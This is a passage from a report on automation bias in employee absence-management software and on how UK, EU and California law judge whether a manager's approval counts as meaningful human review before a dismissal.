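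Managers can check an absence alert against the employee's note, so a wrong alert should be easier to catch than a bad hiring recommendation, but only if they open the note. The hiring results may be a closer guide to decisions based on fitness-to-work systems, whose predictions managers cannot check against a document.

Absence managers also know the employee, whereas the participants in these experiments judged strangers. A manager may remember that someone was going into hospital, and can phone to ask, which gives them evidence the software lacks. But this familiarity also makes selective adherence a bigger risk, because a manager who already thinks an employee is unreliable may see an "unauthorised absence" alert as confirmation.

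Managers usually see the automated alert before the other evidence, and that order could matter too. Kupfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw an automated ranking before reading about the applicants were less satisfied with their decisions, and less confident in their own abilities, than people who read about the applicants first.

Dismissal does more immediate harm than most hiring mistakes and is harder to reverse. The employee loses a job and an income, and may wait months for an appeal or tribunal to correct the error. Managers might therefore take more care than people choosing between invented CVs in an experiment. However, an absence case often reaches dismissal through a series of smaller decisions. The manager who approves the first warning may not feel that they are deciding whether someone keeps their job, even if that warning later makes dismissal possible.

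## When a manager's approval counts as human review in law

Data protection law gives employees extra protection when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. Most of that protection no longer applies if a person was properly involved. An employer whose absence system recommends a dismissal might therefore hope to avoid the stricter rules by having a manager click "approve". Courts and regulators have had to decide how much the manager must do for that approval to count as human involvement.

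In the June timeline, a clerk recorded a 28-day fit note as 8 days, and a manager dismissed the employee without opening the note. If the software had dismissed the employee on its own, the employer would have had to explain the decision, hear the employee's side and have a person reconsider it on request. If the manager's approval counts as human involvement, the employee loses those rights, although the manager did nothing to catch the error.

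Some data protection duties apply whether a manager or an automated system makes the decision. Employers must keep personal data accurate. Employees can ask for a copy of their records and have mistakes corrected, though in practice they have to suspect a mistake before they ask.

### The EU rule and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice this is a ban with three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Automated decisions that use health data need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

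Laux and Ruschemeier identify two weaknesses in Article 22. The article leaves unclear how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being automated, and an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a person really made the decision. An employee who receives a dismissal letter with a manager's name on it cannot tell whether the manager spent two seconds or an hour on the case.

In 2023, the EU Court of Justice decided a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score, which estimated how likely they were to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA might not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because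 it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the question after SCHUFA is whether the automated result was decisive, even if the person responsible had real power to decide differently. A manager's authority to override the system is therefore not enough for an approval to count as human review if the manager simply follows the system.

The ruling applies most naturally to fitness-to-work systems. Suppose an outside company scores how likely each employee is to be absent again, and managers start a dismissal review for almost everyone with a high score. An employee could argue that the score was the real decision. This argument is harder to make about an attendance alert, because the court considered a probability calculated by a separate company, not an employer's own count of missed days. UK courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to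 follow it, because it came after Brexit.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically cutting drivers off from work between 2018 and 2022. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that this was the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR. The case began with a complaint from a French human rights organisation on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

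Uber's software monitored how people drove and how passengers rated them. It temporarily suspended accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Low ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. CNIL, the French regulator, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

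Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. It also said that few people were affected, and that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The company and the regulator therefore disagree about whether a person reviewed the permanent deactivations.

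The authority says Uber has since stopped the practice, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. It may be overturned in the appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of announced GDPR fines, by value, had been annulled or were still being contested.

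If the regulator's account is right, Uber's case was easy, because nobody looked at the decisions before they took effect. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered a harder case in April 2023, in which Uber had deactivated several drivers over alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the system's findings. The court concluded that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. An employer that relies on a manager's approval is in a similar position and may have to show what the manager did.

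The Dutch authority took the same view in draft guidance in March 2025. PPC Land reports that, under the draft, human assessors must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use that power when necessary. The authority also found that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Under the proposal, an organisation could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The proposal was not yet law when the Dutch authority fined Uber.

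### The new UK rules

The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions, so the old rule still covers an automated dismissal from January 2026.

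Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, and Article 22C sets out the safeguards. Article 22D lets ministers make further regulations, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

Under the safeguards, an employer must give the employee information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on what that information should include. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) explains that a general privacy notice is not enough and that people need to understand "the specific aspects of their case that influenced" the decision.

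In the June timeline, such an explanation could have exposed the clerk's mistake. If the letter had stated "our system recorded that your fit note ended on 8 June", rather than only that a manager had found eight days of unauthorised absence, the employee would have known exactly what to correct.

### Tighter limits on health data

The relaxed rules do not extend to decisions based wholly or partly on special category data, which includes information about health. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the draft guidance, sets out three situations in which an employer may automate a significant decision using such data:

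- The decision is based entirely on the employee's explicit consent.
- The decision is necessary for a contract between the employee and an organisation, and a substantial public interest condition applies.
- The law requires or authorises the decision, and a substantial public interest condition applies.

An employer would struggle to fit an automated dismissal into any of these situations. People must be free to refuse consent, and an employee who fears for their job may not feel free. To rely on the employee's contract, an employer would have to explain why it made an automated decision necessary when a manager could have read the fit note. The third situation might cover some calculations of statutory sick pay, but no UK law requires employers to let software dismiss people for being ill.

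If the software assigned the code "unauthorised absence" because of the dates on a fit note, the decision arguably rests at least partly on medical evidence, though an employer might argue that the code describes attendance and not health. The same is true of a Bradford Factor score that counts only sickness.

For most decisions that depend on fit notes, then, employers cannot automate the decision and offer the safeguards afterwards. They need a person to make it, so it matters a great deal whether the manager's involvement is meaningful.

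### Whether a simple trigger is a decision at all

Under the draft guidance, the automated decision rules apply only when a system makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement. Dismissal is clearly significant. A first warning is a less certain case, although the ICO lists "employment opportunities and circumstances" among the things to consider, and a warning can later make dismissal possible.

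The first condition could exclude many absence systems. According to the ICO, a decision requires some evaluation or analysis of personal information, and a system that only applies a simple rule may not be making one. The ICO gives the example of a business that decides which payment cards to accept and uses software to carry out that decision by rejecting the others.

An employer could compare this with a program that sends a warning letter after an employee's fourth absence. The employer could then argue that the managers who wrote the attendance policy made the decision, so the new safeguards do not apply even if nobody looks at the individual case. The comparison is weak when the software also has to work out whether a fit note is valid, which dates it covers and whether three notes belong to one illness. Someone has to interpret medical evidence, whereas checking a card against the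 accepted list takes no judgement.

The ICO's draft guidance does not settle whether a simple trigger counts as a human decision. It separately warns that designing a system does not count as human involvement, because design happens long before any decision about a particular person. Managers who set a trigger in January cannot know whether a clerk will type the wrong date in June. If the final guidance treats simple triggers as human decisions, the employees most exposed to filing errors could have the least protection under these articles.

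### The ICO's test of meaningful human involvement

For a person's involvement to be meaningful, the draft guidance expects them to:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

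The ICO calls this list non-exhaustive and expects it to apply to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks remain automated. Employers should also record how a person was involved and consider how far the decision relies on profiling, since reviewers can find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge.

The table applies this draft test to invented versions of the June case, on the assumption that the absence system makes a decision and doesn't just apply a simple rule.

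| What happens before the employee is dismissed | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The software sends the dismissal letter itself | Solely automated |
| A clerk types in the dates, and the software does the rest | Solely automated, because entering data is not reviewing the decision |
| HR reviews one dismissal in ten, but not this one | Solely automated |
| A manager clicks "approve" without looking at the case | Solely automated, because the approval is a rubber stamp |
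| A manager studies the attendance printout but does not open the fit note | Unclear |
| A manager reads the fit note, speaks to the employee and is free to cancel the dismissal | Meaningful human involvement |

The ICO expects a person to be involved before the employer applies the decision, so even a careful appeal manager cannot turn an automated dismissal into a human decision. The appeal could still serve as one of the safeguards.

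The ICO's attendance example shows why the fifth row is unclear. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful human involvement. It does not say whether the manager checked anything besides the clocking-in data, so an employer might conclude that reading the attendance record is always enough.

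That reading would be risky in a sickness case, because the fit note is part of the "relevant data" and a manager who reads only the printout sees the clerk's version of it. A record of lateness, by contrast, often has no equivalent document behind it. A fairer reading of the draft is that managers need to look at any evidence that could show the flag is wrong.

A trained manager with full authority can meet the legal test and still show automation bias, for example by opening the fit note and misreading it as supporting the alert. A decision may also fail the test without any automation bias if the manager had no way to see the note. The test concerns how the manager took part in the decision, and a tribunal judging the dismissal itself will apply employment law.

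### What the ICO found among employers

The ICO has compared what employers say about human review with what they do, although only in recruitment. More than 30 employers spoke to it voluntarily, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence indicated the tools were making solely automated decisions.

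The employers typically told hiring managers to review every applicant's score on a dashboard and choose whom to take forward. But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants' scores or answers.

In one ICO case study, a tool rates applicants red, amber or green and shows the manager their answers. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had the evidence, the training and the power to decide differently.

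The same manager can therefore make some decisions that count as human and others that do not, even with the same tool on the same day. If a manager approved some absence alerts without reading them, the employer could not defend those approvals by showing that the manager had checked other alerts, or that a policy tells managers to check every case.

The findings have limits. The employers volunteered, so they may have been more confident about their practices than other employers, or more interested in improving them, and the ICO did not measure how often managers wrongly rejected someone. Absence managers also usually have more time for each case than recruiters do, because they deal with fewer people. Still, the employers sincerely described something as human review that the regulator did not count as such, and an HR department could easily make the same mistake about attendance alerts.

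The ICO lets employers either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in every decision, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. An employer that wrongly believes its managers are reviewing cases is likely to do neither. If the software uses fit notes, the limits on health data may rule out the second option.

### Whether the guidance is final

The ICO's guidance was apparently still a draft in mid-November 2026. The ICO published the draft on 31 March, and its consultation (2026) closed on 29 May. The ICO had planned to publish the final version in spring 2026, according to *Technology*, its list of guidance in development. But on 13 November its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

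The previous guidance remains available until the ICO finishes the update, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Employers can use the draft to gauge how the regulator interprets the new articles, but details such as the exception for simple rules may change. The articles themselves have applied since February.

Regulations that came into force on 12 May require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *Automated decision-making* (2026), Burges Salmon expected the code later in the year. The November advertising report still referred to it as future work.

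Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the wider legal landscape "patchy and confused" in its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee said it had heard about AI that flags workers for disciplinary action "without reasonable cause". It argued that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

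### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Under the GDPR and the UK articles, the main question is whether a person made the decision. The EU's AI Act also covers whether that person can oversee the system properly, and it mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

The Act applies these rules to high-risk AI systems, which include AI intended for dismissal decisions or for monitoring workers' behaviour. A program that only counts absences using rules written by people probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI, while a system that reads fit notes or predicts future absence is more likely to meet it. The Act generally does not cover UK employers whose staff are all in the UK.

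Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Article 26 requires deployers, here employers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. The duty to make people aware of the bias falls on the provider, but the employer controls many of the conditions that produce it. The provider can change the software's screen and instructions, but not how many alerts a manager must clear or whether the employer blames managers who cancel them. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can be read as giving employers a similar duty, but its text does not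 mention automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough. A provider might respond to the duty only by displaying a notice, such as "AI can make mistakes, so please check". The *Check the box!* experiment somewhat supports this concern, since its warning increased checking but did not significantly improve choices. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act requires oversight to be effective, so providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely.

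Enforcing that duty would be difficult. A single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the manager could have made the same mistake for another reason. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on psychologists who examine how the employer organised its oversight. Such experts could, for instance, use time stamps to show that a manager who approved 40 absence alerts in two minutes could not plausibly have read 40 fit notes.

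Pushing managers to resist the system also has drawbacks. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers might design systems so that people reject too many outputs, because the Act mentions excessive reliance but not excessive distrust. They suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias instead of giving fixed instructions for every system. The standards could include a psychologist-verified checklist of the bias's causes and remedies.

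They also find a gap in the Act's definition of high risk. Providers can exempt some systems after assessing the risk themselves, including certain systems not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Automation bias undermines this exemption because a tool meant only to support a manager's decision can end up determining it. The gap is narrower for absence systems because the Act does not exempt systems that profile people, as one that predicts an employee's future absence would.

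Complying with the AI Act would not settle whether a decision was automated under the GDPR. An employer could buy compliant software, train its managers and warn them about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if the managers still let the system's output decide the case, the decision could count as automated under the SCHUFA ruling.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

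### California's law on automated discipline and dismissal

California's SB 947 takes a more direct approach by specifying what a human reviewer must do before an employer disciplines or dismisses someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In 2025 he had vetoed a broader bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, who also wrote SB 947. HR Dive reported that Newsom objected to notification requirements covering "even the most innocuous tools" and to restrictions he considered too broad.

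The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to make disciplinary or termination decisions. If an employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations or witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

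This requires more than a person's involvement, because the reviewer has to find support for the output. But the law allows the reviewer to use the same data as the system, so in a case like the June one, a reviewer could treat the alert as corroborated because it matches the clerk's entry. The reviewer may check the doctor's note itself, but the law does not specifically require it.

When an employer announces a decision that relied primarily on a system, it must also give the employee a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must disclose this reliance, state that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and tell the employee whom to contact. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. An earlier version of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have entitled workers to a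 copy of the most recent 12 months of that data. A copy would be more likely than a general description to reveal a wrong date.

Many absence systems may fall outside the law. It covers computational processes "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produce a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation, but it excludes calculators and databases. A tool that predicts who will be absent is probably covered. Courts or regulators will have to decide whether software that adds up missed shifts is covered too. An employer could argue that it is only a calculator, while an employee could reply that it classifies absences as unauthorised and recommends discipline.

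An employer might also claim that its manager relied mainly on their own judgement, so the duties to corroborate and notify never arose. The law helps with the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. In a case about reliance on a system or the duty to corroborate, someone must first show that the employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer with no record of what its manager checked could struggle to prove either.

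Employees depend on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to bring those cases. An earlier version of the law would have let workers sue for damages themselves, but legislators removed that provision. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a court can also order other remedies, including punitive damages. Unions and employers can agree to opt out if their collective agreement contains its own protection from algorithmic management.

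## How tribunals judge dismissals based on a wrong absence record

When a UK employer dismisses someone because its system recorded an absence as unauthorised, an employment tribunal asks whether the employer acted reasonably in relying on that record. The record may explain why the manager dismissed the employee, but it is not enough on its own to defend the dismissal. An employer can make an honest mistake and still dismiss fairly, so these cases usually depend on what checking was reasonable.

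This test is separate from the data protection question of whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so a manager could be meaningfully involved and still dismiss someone unfairly.

### The test for unfair dismissal

Under section 98 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, the employer must first show that it dismissed the employee for a reason the law accepts, such as conduct, capability or "some other substantial reason". The tribunal then decides whether it was reasonable to treat that reason as sufficient to dismiss, given the employer's size and administrative resources.

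In misconduct cases, tribunals break this down using a test from British Home Stores v Burchell, a 1978 case. In the June timeline, a clerk typed 8 days instead of 28 and a manager dismissed the employee without opening the attached fit note. A tribunal might approach that case as follows:

1. What was the real reason? The manager dismissed the employee for unauthorised absence. A reason can be genuine even if it is mistaken.
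2. Did the manager honestly believe it? Yes, because the printout showed eight unauthorised days.
3. Did the manager have reasonable grounds? The printout provided some, but the same record contained a note that contradicted it.
4. Did the employer investigate reasonably? This is its weakest point, because nobody opened the note or spoke to the employee.
5. Was dismissal within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer? It might have been if the absence really had been unauthorised, since the employee was on a final warning. That would not make up for a poor investigation.

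Employers do not have to make every possible check. The investigation only has to fall within the range that a reasonable employer might choose.

A tribunal also may not decide the case as if it were the manager. In 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT), which hears appeals on points of law, set aside a finding that the law firm Fieldfisher had unfairly dismissed a lawyer over harassment allegations. According to Solicitors Journal's *Fieldfisher v Rustambekov*, the original tribunal had substituted its own view of the evidence instead of asking whether the firm had reasonable grounds for its belief. The firm had three sources of evidence for the main allegation, including WhatsApp messages from the time, whereas everything the manager read in the June timeline came from one number that a clerk had typed.

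### When an honest mistake is still unfair

The closest precedent for a faulty absence record is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Sakharkar v Northern Foods Grocery Group Ltd* (2011). Saleem Sakharkar had worked for the company for 17 years. Its absence policy had four stages. After his second-stage warning, two more absences within 12 months would lead to a third-stage warning. He was off for 56 days with stress and depression, which the company agreed not to count, and then had two single days off with migraine. The second of those days fell just outside the 12 months, but a manager counted it and gave him the third-stage warning. He had further absences, and the company dismissed him in November 2008.

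Nobody noticed the mistake until a preliminary tribunal hearing. Sakharkar, his union representative, his lawyers and the manager had all missed it. The employment tribunal therefore considered the mistake reasonable and the dismissal fair, although it admitted that its finding seemed harsh.

The EAT agreed that an employer can be wrong and still act reasonably. It cited a case in which a school fairly dismissed an employee who refused to work to a new job description, because the school reasonably but wrongly believed the contract allowed the change. But it ruled Sakharkar's dismissal unfair. The company's own policy made the personnel department responsible for auditing absence levels and helping managers apply the rules fairly, and a personnel officer had to attend the final review and dismissal meetings. The original tribunal should have taken those resources into account.

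An employer that blames its software faces the same difficulty. Even if the manager had good reason to trust the record, the tribunal can ask who was responsible for checking it. A large employer with an HR department has more ways to find a mistake than a shop owner who keeps records in a spreadsheet, so a tribunal is likely to expect more of it. However, Sakharkar's case concerned a manager's miscount, not a software error. An employer whose policy doesn't make anyone responsible for auditing absences might also argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

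The June mistake was also much easier to find, because the employer only had to open an attachment. To spot the error in Sakharkar's case, someone had to remember which absences did not count and work out when the 12 months had ended.

Tribunals do not normally reopen earlier warnings, but the EAT held that they can take account of one that was "manifestly inappropriate". This could help the employee in the TUC's fit note case, whose dismissal depended on a final written warning, if that warning was based on similar errors.

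A post on the UK Labour Law Blog goes further than the EAT, arguing that no reasonable employer could dismiss someone solely on a system's recommendation, because the data should only be the start of an investigation. A person must also hear the employee's explanation and any appeal. The post adds that an employer whose software combines many kinds of data may struggle to show its main reason for the dismissal. That problem is more likely with a predictive score than with a count of missed days. The post is a legal argument, not a ruling, and a tribunal would still look at the facts of each case.

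Tesco dismissed Julie Churcher, a sales assistant for 26 years, after wrongly declaring her absent without leave while she was on holiday. Because she was away, she could not appeal or respond to the letters about disciplinary hearings. In *Monica Atwal gives a lawyer’s reaction to the unfair dismissal*, the solicitor called the case a "process failure" and noted that "we are all reliant on computer records". Tesco accepted that the dismissal was unfair, so the case gives little guidance on how much checking would have been enough.

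### Bad faith despite valid fit notes

An employer cannot claim an honest mistake if its managers knew the absence record was wrong. Mr Manir, a customer service adviser at Computershare, was on long-term sick leave with anxiety. The company had accepted his fit notes and arranged welfare meetings. In December 2019 a senior manager took over, reclassified the absence as unauthorised and started disciplinary action for gross misconduct. Manir did not receive the invitations to the hearing, and the company dismissed him in his absence.

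According to Casemine's summary of the judgment in *Mr K Manir v. Computershare Services Ltd*, the tribunal found that two managers had acted in bad faith. They had decided in advance to dismiss Manir and used the absence-without-leave process as a "quick fix" to remove staff on long-term sick leave. One of them acted as note-taker and later decided his appeal.

The managers created the false classification themselves and were not misled by a system, so this was not automation bias. In an attendance record, a deliberate change like this could look the same as a clerk's mistake. An investigator would need to know who changed the code and what they wrote to colleagues about it, and Manir relied on internal emails.

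He won £2,352.90 in notice pay and £4,293.76 for unfair dismissal. The tribunal had reduced the unfair dismissal compensation by 25% because he had sent valid fit notes late and had not told the company about his difficulties.

### Dismissals for ill health

In an ill-health case, the tribunal looks at whether the employer had current medical evidence and properly consulted the employee. Consultation lets the employee correct an outdated record, describe any treatment and suggest changes to the job.

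Ms Kayongo's case against London Underground also shows that an employer's genuine belief is not enough to make a dismissal fair. She had been absent for about 135 weeks in total, and the employer's policy allowed dismissal after 39 weeks if an employee's health prevented them from doing their job. The tribunal accepted that London Underground had legitimate concerns and honestly believed she could no longer do her job. Gordons reports that she still won her unfair dismissal claim and parts of her disability discrimination claim. The dismissal was unfair because the appeal officer relied on an old occupational health report despite her later fit notes.

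In another case, an NHS trust in Morecambe Bay dismissed Ms Kitching, a cleaner, in June 2023 after 406 days of sickness absence. Three occupational health reports had concluded that she was disabled, but one from January 2021 concluded that she was not. Irwin Mitchell's *Medical reports and disability* (2025) explains that the trust followed the most recent report and ignored the other three. The trust also dismissed her without getting updated medical information, while her attendance was improving. The tribunal called the trust's denial of her disability "irrational and wrong", according to Employee Benefits. An absence system that displayed only the latest report could cause a manager to make the same error.

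Managers can also defer to a policy much as they might to software. Ms Caroline, a security supervisor at Aberdeen Airport, reached successive absence triggers after shoulder surgery, Covid-19 and several minor illnesses. Her manager believed that the attendance policy left him no alternative to dismissal, and the judge called this a classic example of "tunnel vision", according to Irwin Mitchell's *Disability discrimination* (2026). The occupational health report stated that she was unlikely to meet the legal definition of disability, which the manager wrongly took to mean that she had no underlying health condition.

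Caroline's dismissal was unfair because the manager did not properly consider the reasons for her absences, and the employer had no evidence that they had disrupted its work. There is no sign in the published account that anyone miscounted the absences. A manager can therefore check every date in an absence system and still dismiss someone unfairly.

A flawed appeal process can also make a dismissal unfair. DHL dismissed a lorry driver, Mr Milrine, after he had been off work for more than two years. According to Howes Percival's *Unfair dismissal*, one manager declined to hear his appeal, a replacement did not arrive on time, and no appeal took place. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Milrine v DHL Services Limited* (2026), the judge held that the defects were so severe that the only proper conclusion was unfair dismissal. The appeal in the June timeline had a less obvious defect. It took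 place, but the appeal manager never looked at the one document that could have changed the outcome.

### Advice from HR and output from software

In Shing v University of the Arts London (2026), the EAT considered how far HR may influence a manager's decision on dismissal. The university had dismissed Mr Shing, a senior lecturer, over a relationship with a mature student. He argued that HR's involvement made the dismissal unfair, relying on Ramphal v Department for Transport, which lawyers had often read as limiting HR to advice on law and procedure.

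The EAT interpreted Ramphal more narrowly, according to VWV's *EAT Clarifies The Limits Of HR's Involvement In Dismissal Decisions* (2026). If HR or anyone else outside the proper process puts undue pressure on the decision-maker, a tribunal can count that against the employer. But HR may advise on the difference between misconduct and gross misconduct, which helps keep decisions consistent. In Shing's case, HR drafted the dismissal letter only after the manager had made his decision. An HR officer can even be the decision-maker in an appropriate case, according to National Law Review's *EAT Decision Clarifies HR’s Role in Dismissals*.

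In a 2025 case against the Financial Conduct Authority, HR's script for a disciplinary hearing described one of the employee's answers as "evasive", and the dismissal letter repeated the word. According to Irwin Mitchell's *Is a dismissal likely to be unfair*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal found some merit in the argument that this kind of framing could influence the outcome, but no evidence that the manager had already made up his mind.

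These rulings are about people, so they apply to software only by analogy. A manager can probably use a system's summary or draft letter without making the dismissal unfair, as long as the manager decides independently. If a senior colleague pushes the manager to follow an alert, a tribunal could treat that as undue pressure. It might take a similar view of a target for clearing alerts quickly, although this is more speculative.

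But the rulings do not allow a manager to treat an alert as if a colleague had checked the facts. An HR adviser who explains what counts as gross misconduct helps the manager judge what happened, whereas an alert that reads "unauthorised absence" is a factual claim that may be wrong. A manager can also ask an adviser where a date came from, while an alert may give no source. The fact that an HR officer can sometimes make the decision does not mean that software can, because someone has to listen to the employee's explanation and weigh it.

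Employers also need a record of the manager's reasoning. The manager who dismissed Shing died before the hearing, and the tribunal reconstructed his reasons from documents written at the time. If the only record were a click on "approve", a tribunal would have little evidence of the manager's reasons.

### Disability discrimination

An employee whose absence is linked to a disability may have a second claim under section 15 of the Equality Act 2010, which covers unfavourable treatment because of something that arises from a disability. In *Mr J Adu v Mitie Limited*, the Employment Tribunal had to decide whether the employee's absence arose from his disability, whether the employer dismissed him because of it, and whether dismissal was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The employer's good faith matters less in this kind of claim because a manager's honest belief does not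 settle any of these questions.

An employer may have a defence if it did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have known. But Irwin Mitchell warns that an employer cannot claim ignorance just because nobody told it directly or because occupational health got it wrong. Kitching won her case against Morecambe Bay even though the trust had a report stating that she was not disabled.

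The trust argued that it needed to maintain acceptable attendance, protect colleagues from extra work and keep services running. The tribunal ruled that past absences alone could not justify the dismissal, because those aims depended on how often she was likely to be absent in future. By that reasoning, a Bradford Factor score would not justify dismissing a disabled employee on its own, even if the software calculated it correctly. But Kitching's case is a first-instance decision, so other tribunals do not have to follow it.

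Employers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff. About 85% of Kitching's absences were due to her disability, and the tribunal found that the trust should have consulted occupational health and raised her absence triggers accordingly. It should also have let her work fewer hours in her usual workplace. The trust had called this a "logistical nightmare", although it had 148 cleaners and bank staff and had not tried the arrangement. Kitching received £49,147.50. Employers would find it harder to make such adjustments with an absence system whose triggers cannot be changed for individual staff.

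The June employee could bring a disability claim only if the illness was part of a long-term condition that substantially affected daily activities. Someone who was ill for four weeks and then recovered could probably claim only unfair dismissal.

### Changes from January 2027

Employees currently usually need two years' service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, but they are protected from discrimination from their first day. On 1 January 2027 the service requirement will fall to six months in England, Scotland and Wales. The UK Government's *Factsheet* estimates that about 6.3 million employees have between six months and two years of service. Mondaq explains that the new rules depend on the effective date of termination, so they can cover someone who receives notice in December and leaves in January.

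If the June employee had started work in September 2025, they could not have brought an ordinary unfair dismissal claim after nine months, however obvious the clerk's mistake. An employee in the same position in June 2027 will be able to bring one. The right to request written reasons for a dismissal will also begin at six months, which could help more employees find out that their employer relied on a wrong date.

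The cap on compensatory awards will end on the same day. It is currently £123,543 or 52 weeks' gross pay, whichever is lower. In Caroline's case, the tribunal calculated a compensatory award of £39,308.15, but the cap reduced it to £37,779.21. Few awards reach the cap, and the median unfair dismissal award in 2023/24 was £6,746, so the shorter qualifying period will probably affect more people than the end of the cap.

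Acas is also revising its code of practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures, and the law firm HSF Kramer reports that the new version should take effect in 2027. Tribunals must take the code into account in relevant cases. In some claims they can raise or lower an award by up to 25% if the employer or employee unreasonably fails to follow it.

In a consultation that ran from 30 July to 23 September, Acas (2026) asked whether the use of AI in these procedures raises issues that the code or its guidance should address. It asked for views on benefits, risks and practical problems but did not propose rules on AI. Because the question was only about AI, new guidance might not cover absence systems that use fixed rules.

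Other parts of the draft would apply whatever technology the employer uses. They call for objective fact-finding before formal action. An employer that invites someone to a disciplinary meeting would also have to say what it had done to resolve the matter informally, or why it had done nothing. In the June timeline, phoning the employee would have been an obvious informal step.

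## Changing what the manager sees and does before deciding

In the June timeline, the fit note was attached to the record, but the manager never opened it. An employer can change this step by redesigning the screen, adding a task the manager must complete before approving anything, or training and assessing managers differently. Researchers have tested most of these ideas, but mainly on medical diagnosis, quizzes and other tasks outside HR.

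A useful design has to raise managers' sensitivity to wrong flags, not just make them reject more alerts.

### Steps that make people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes a person stop and think before accepting a recommendation. Medicine and aviation have long used such steps, including checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

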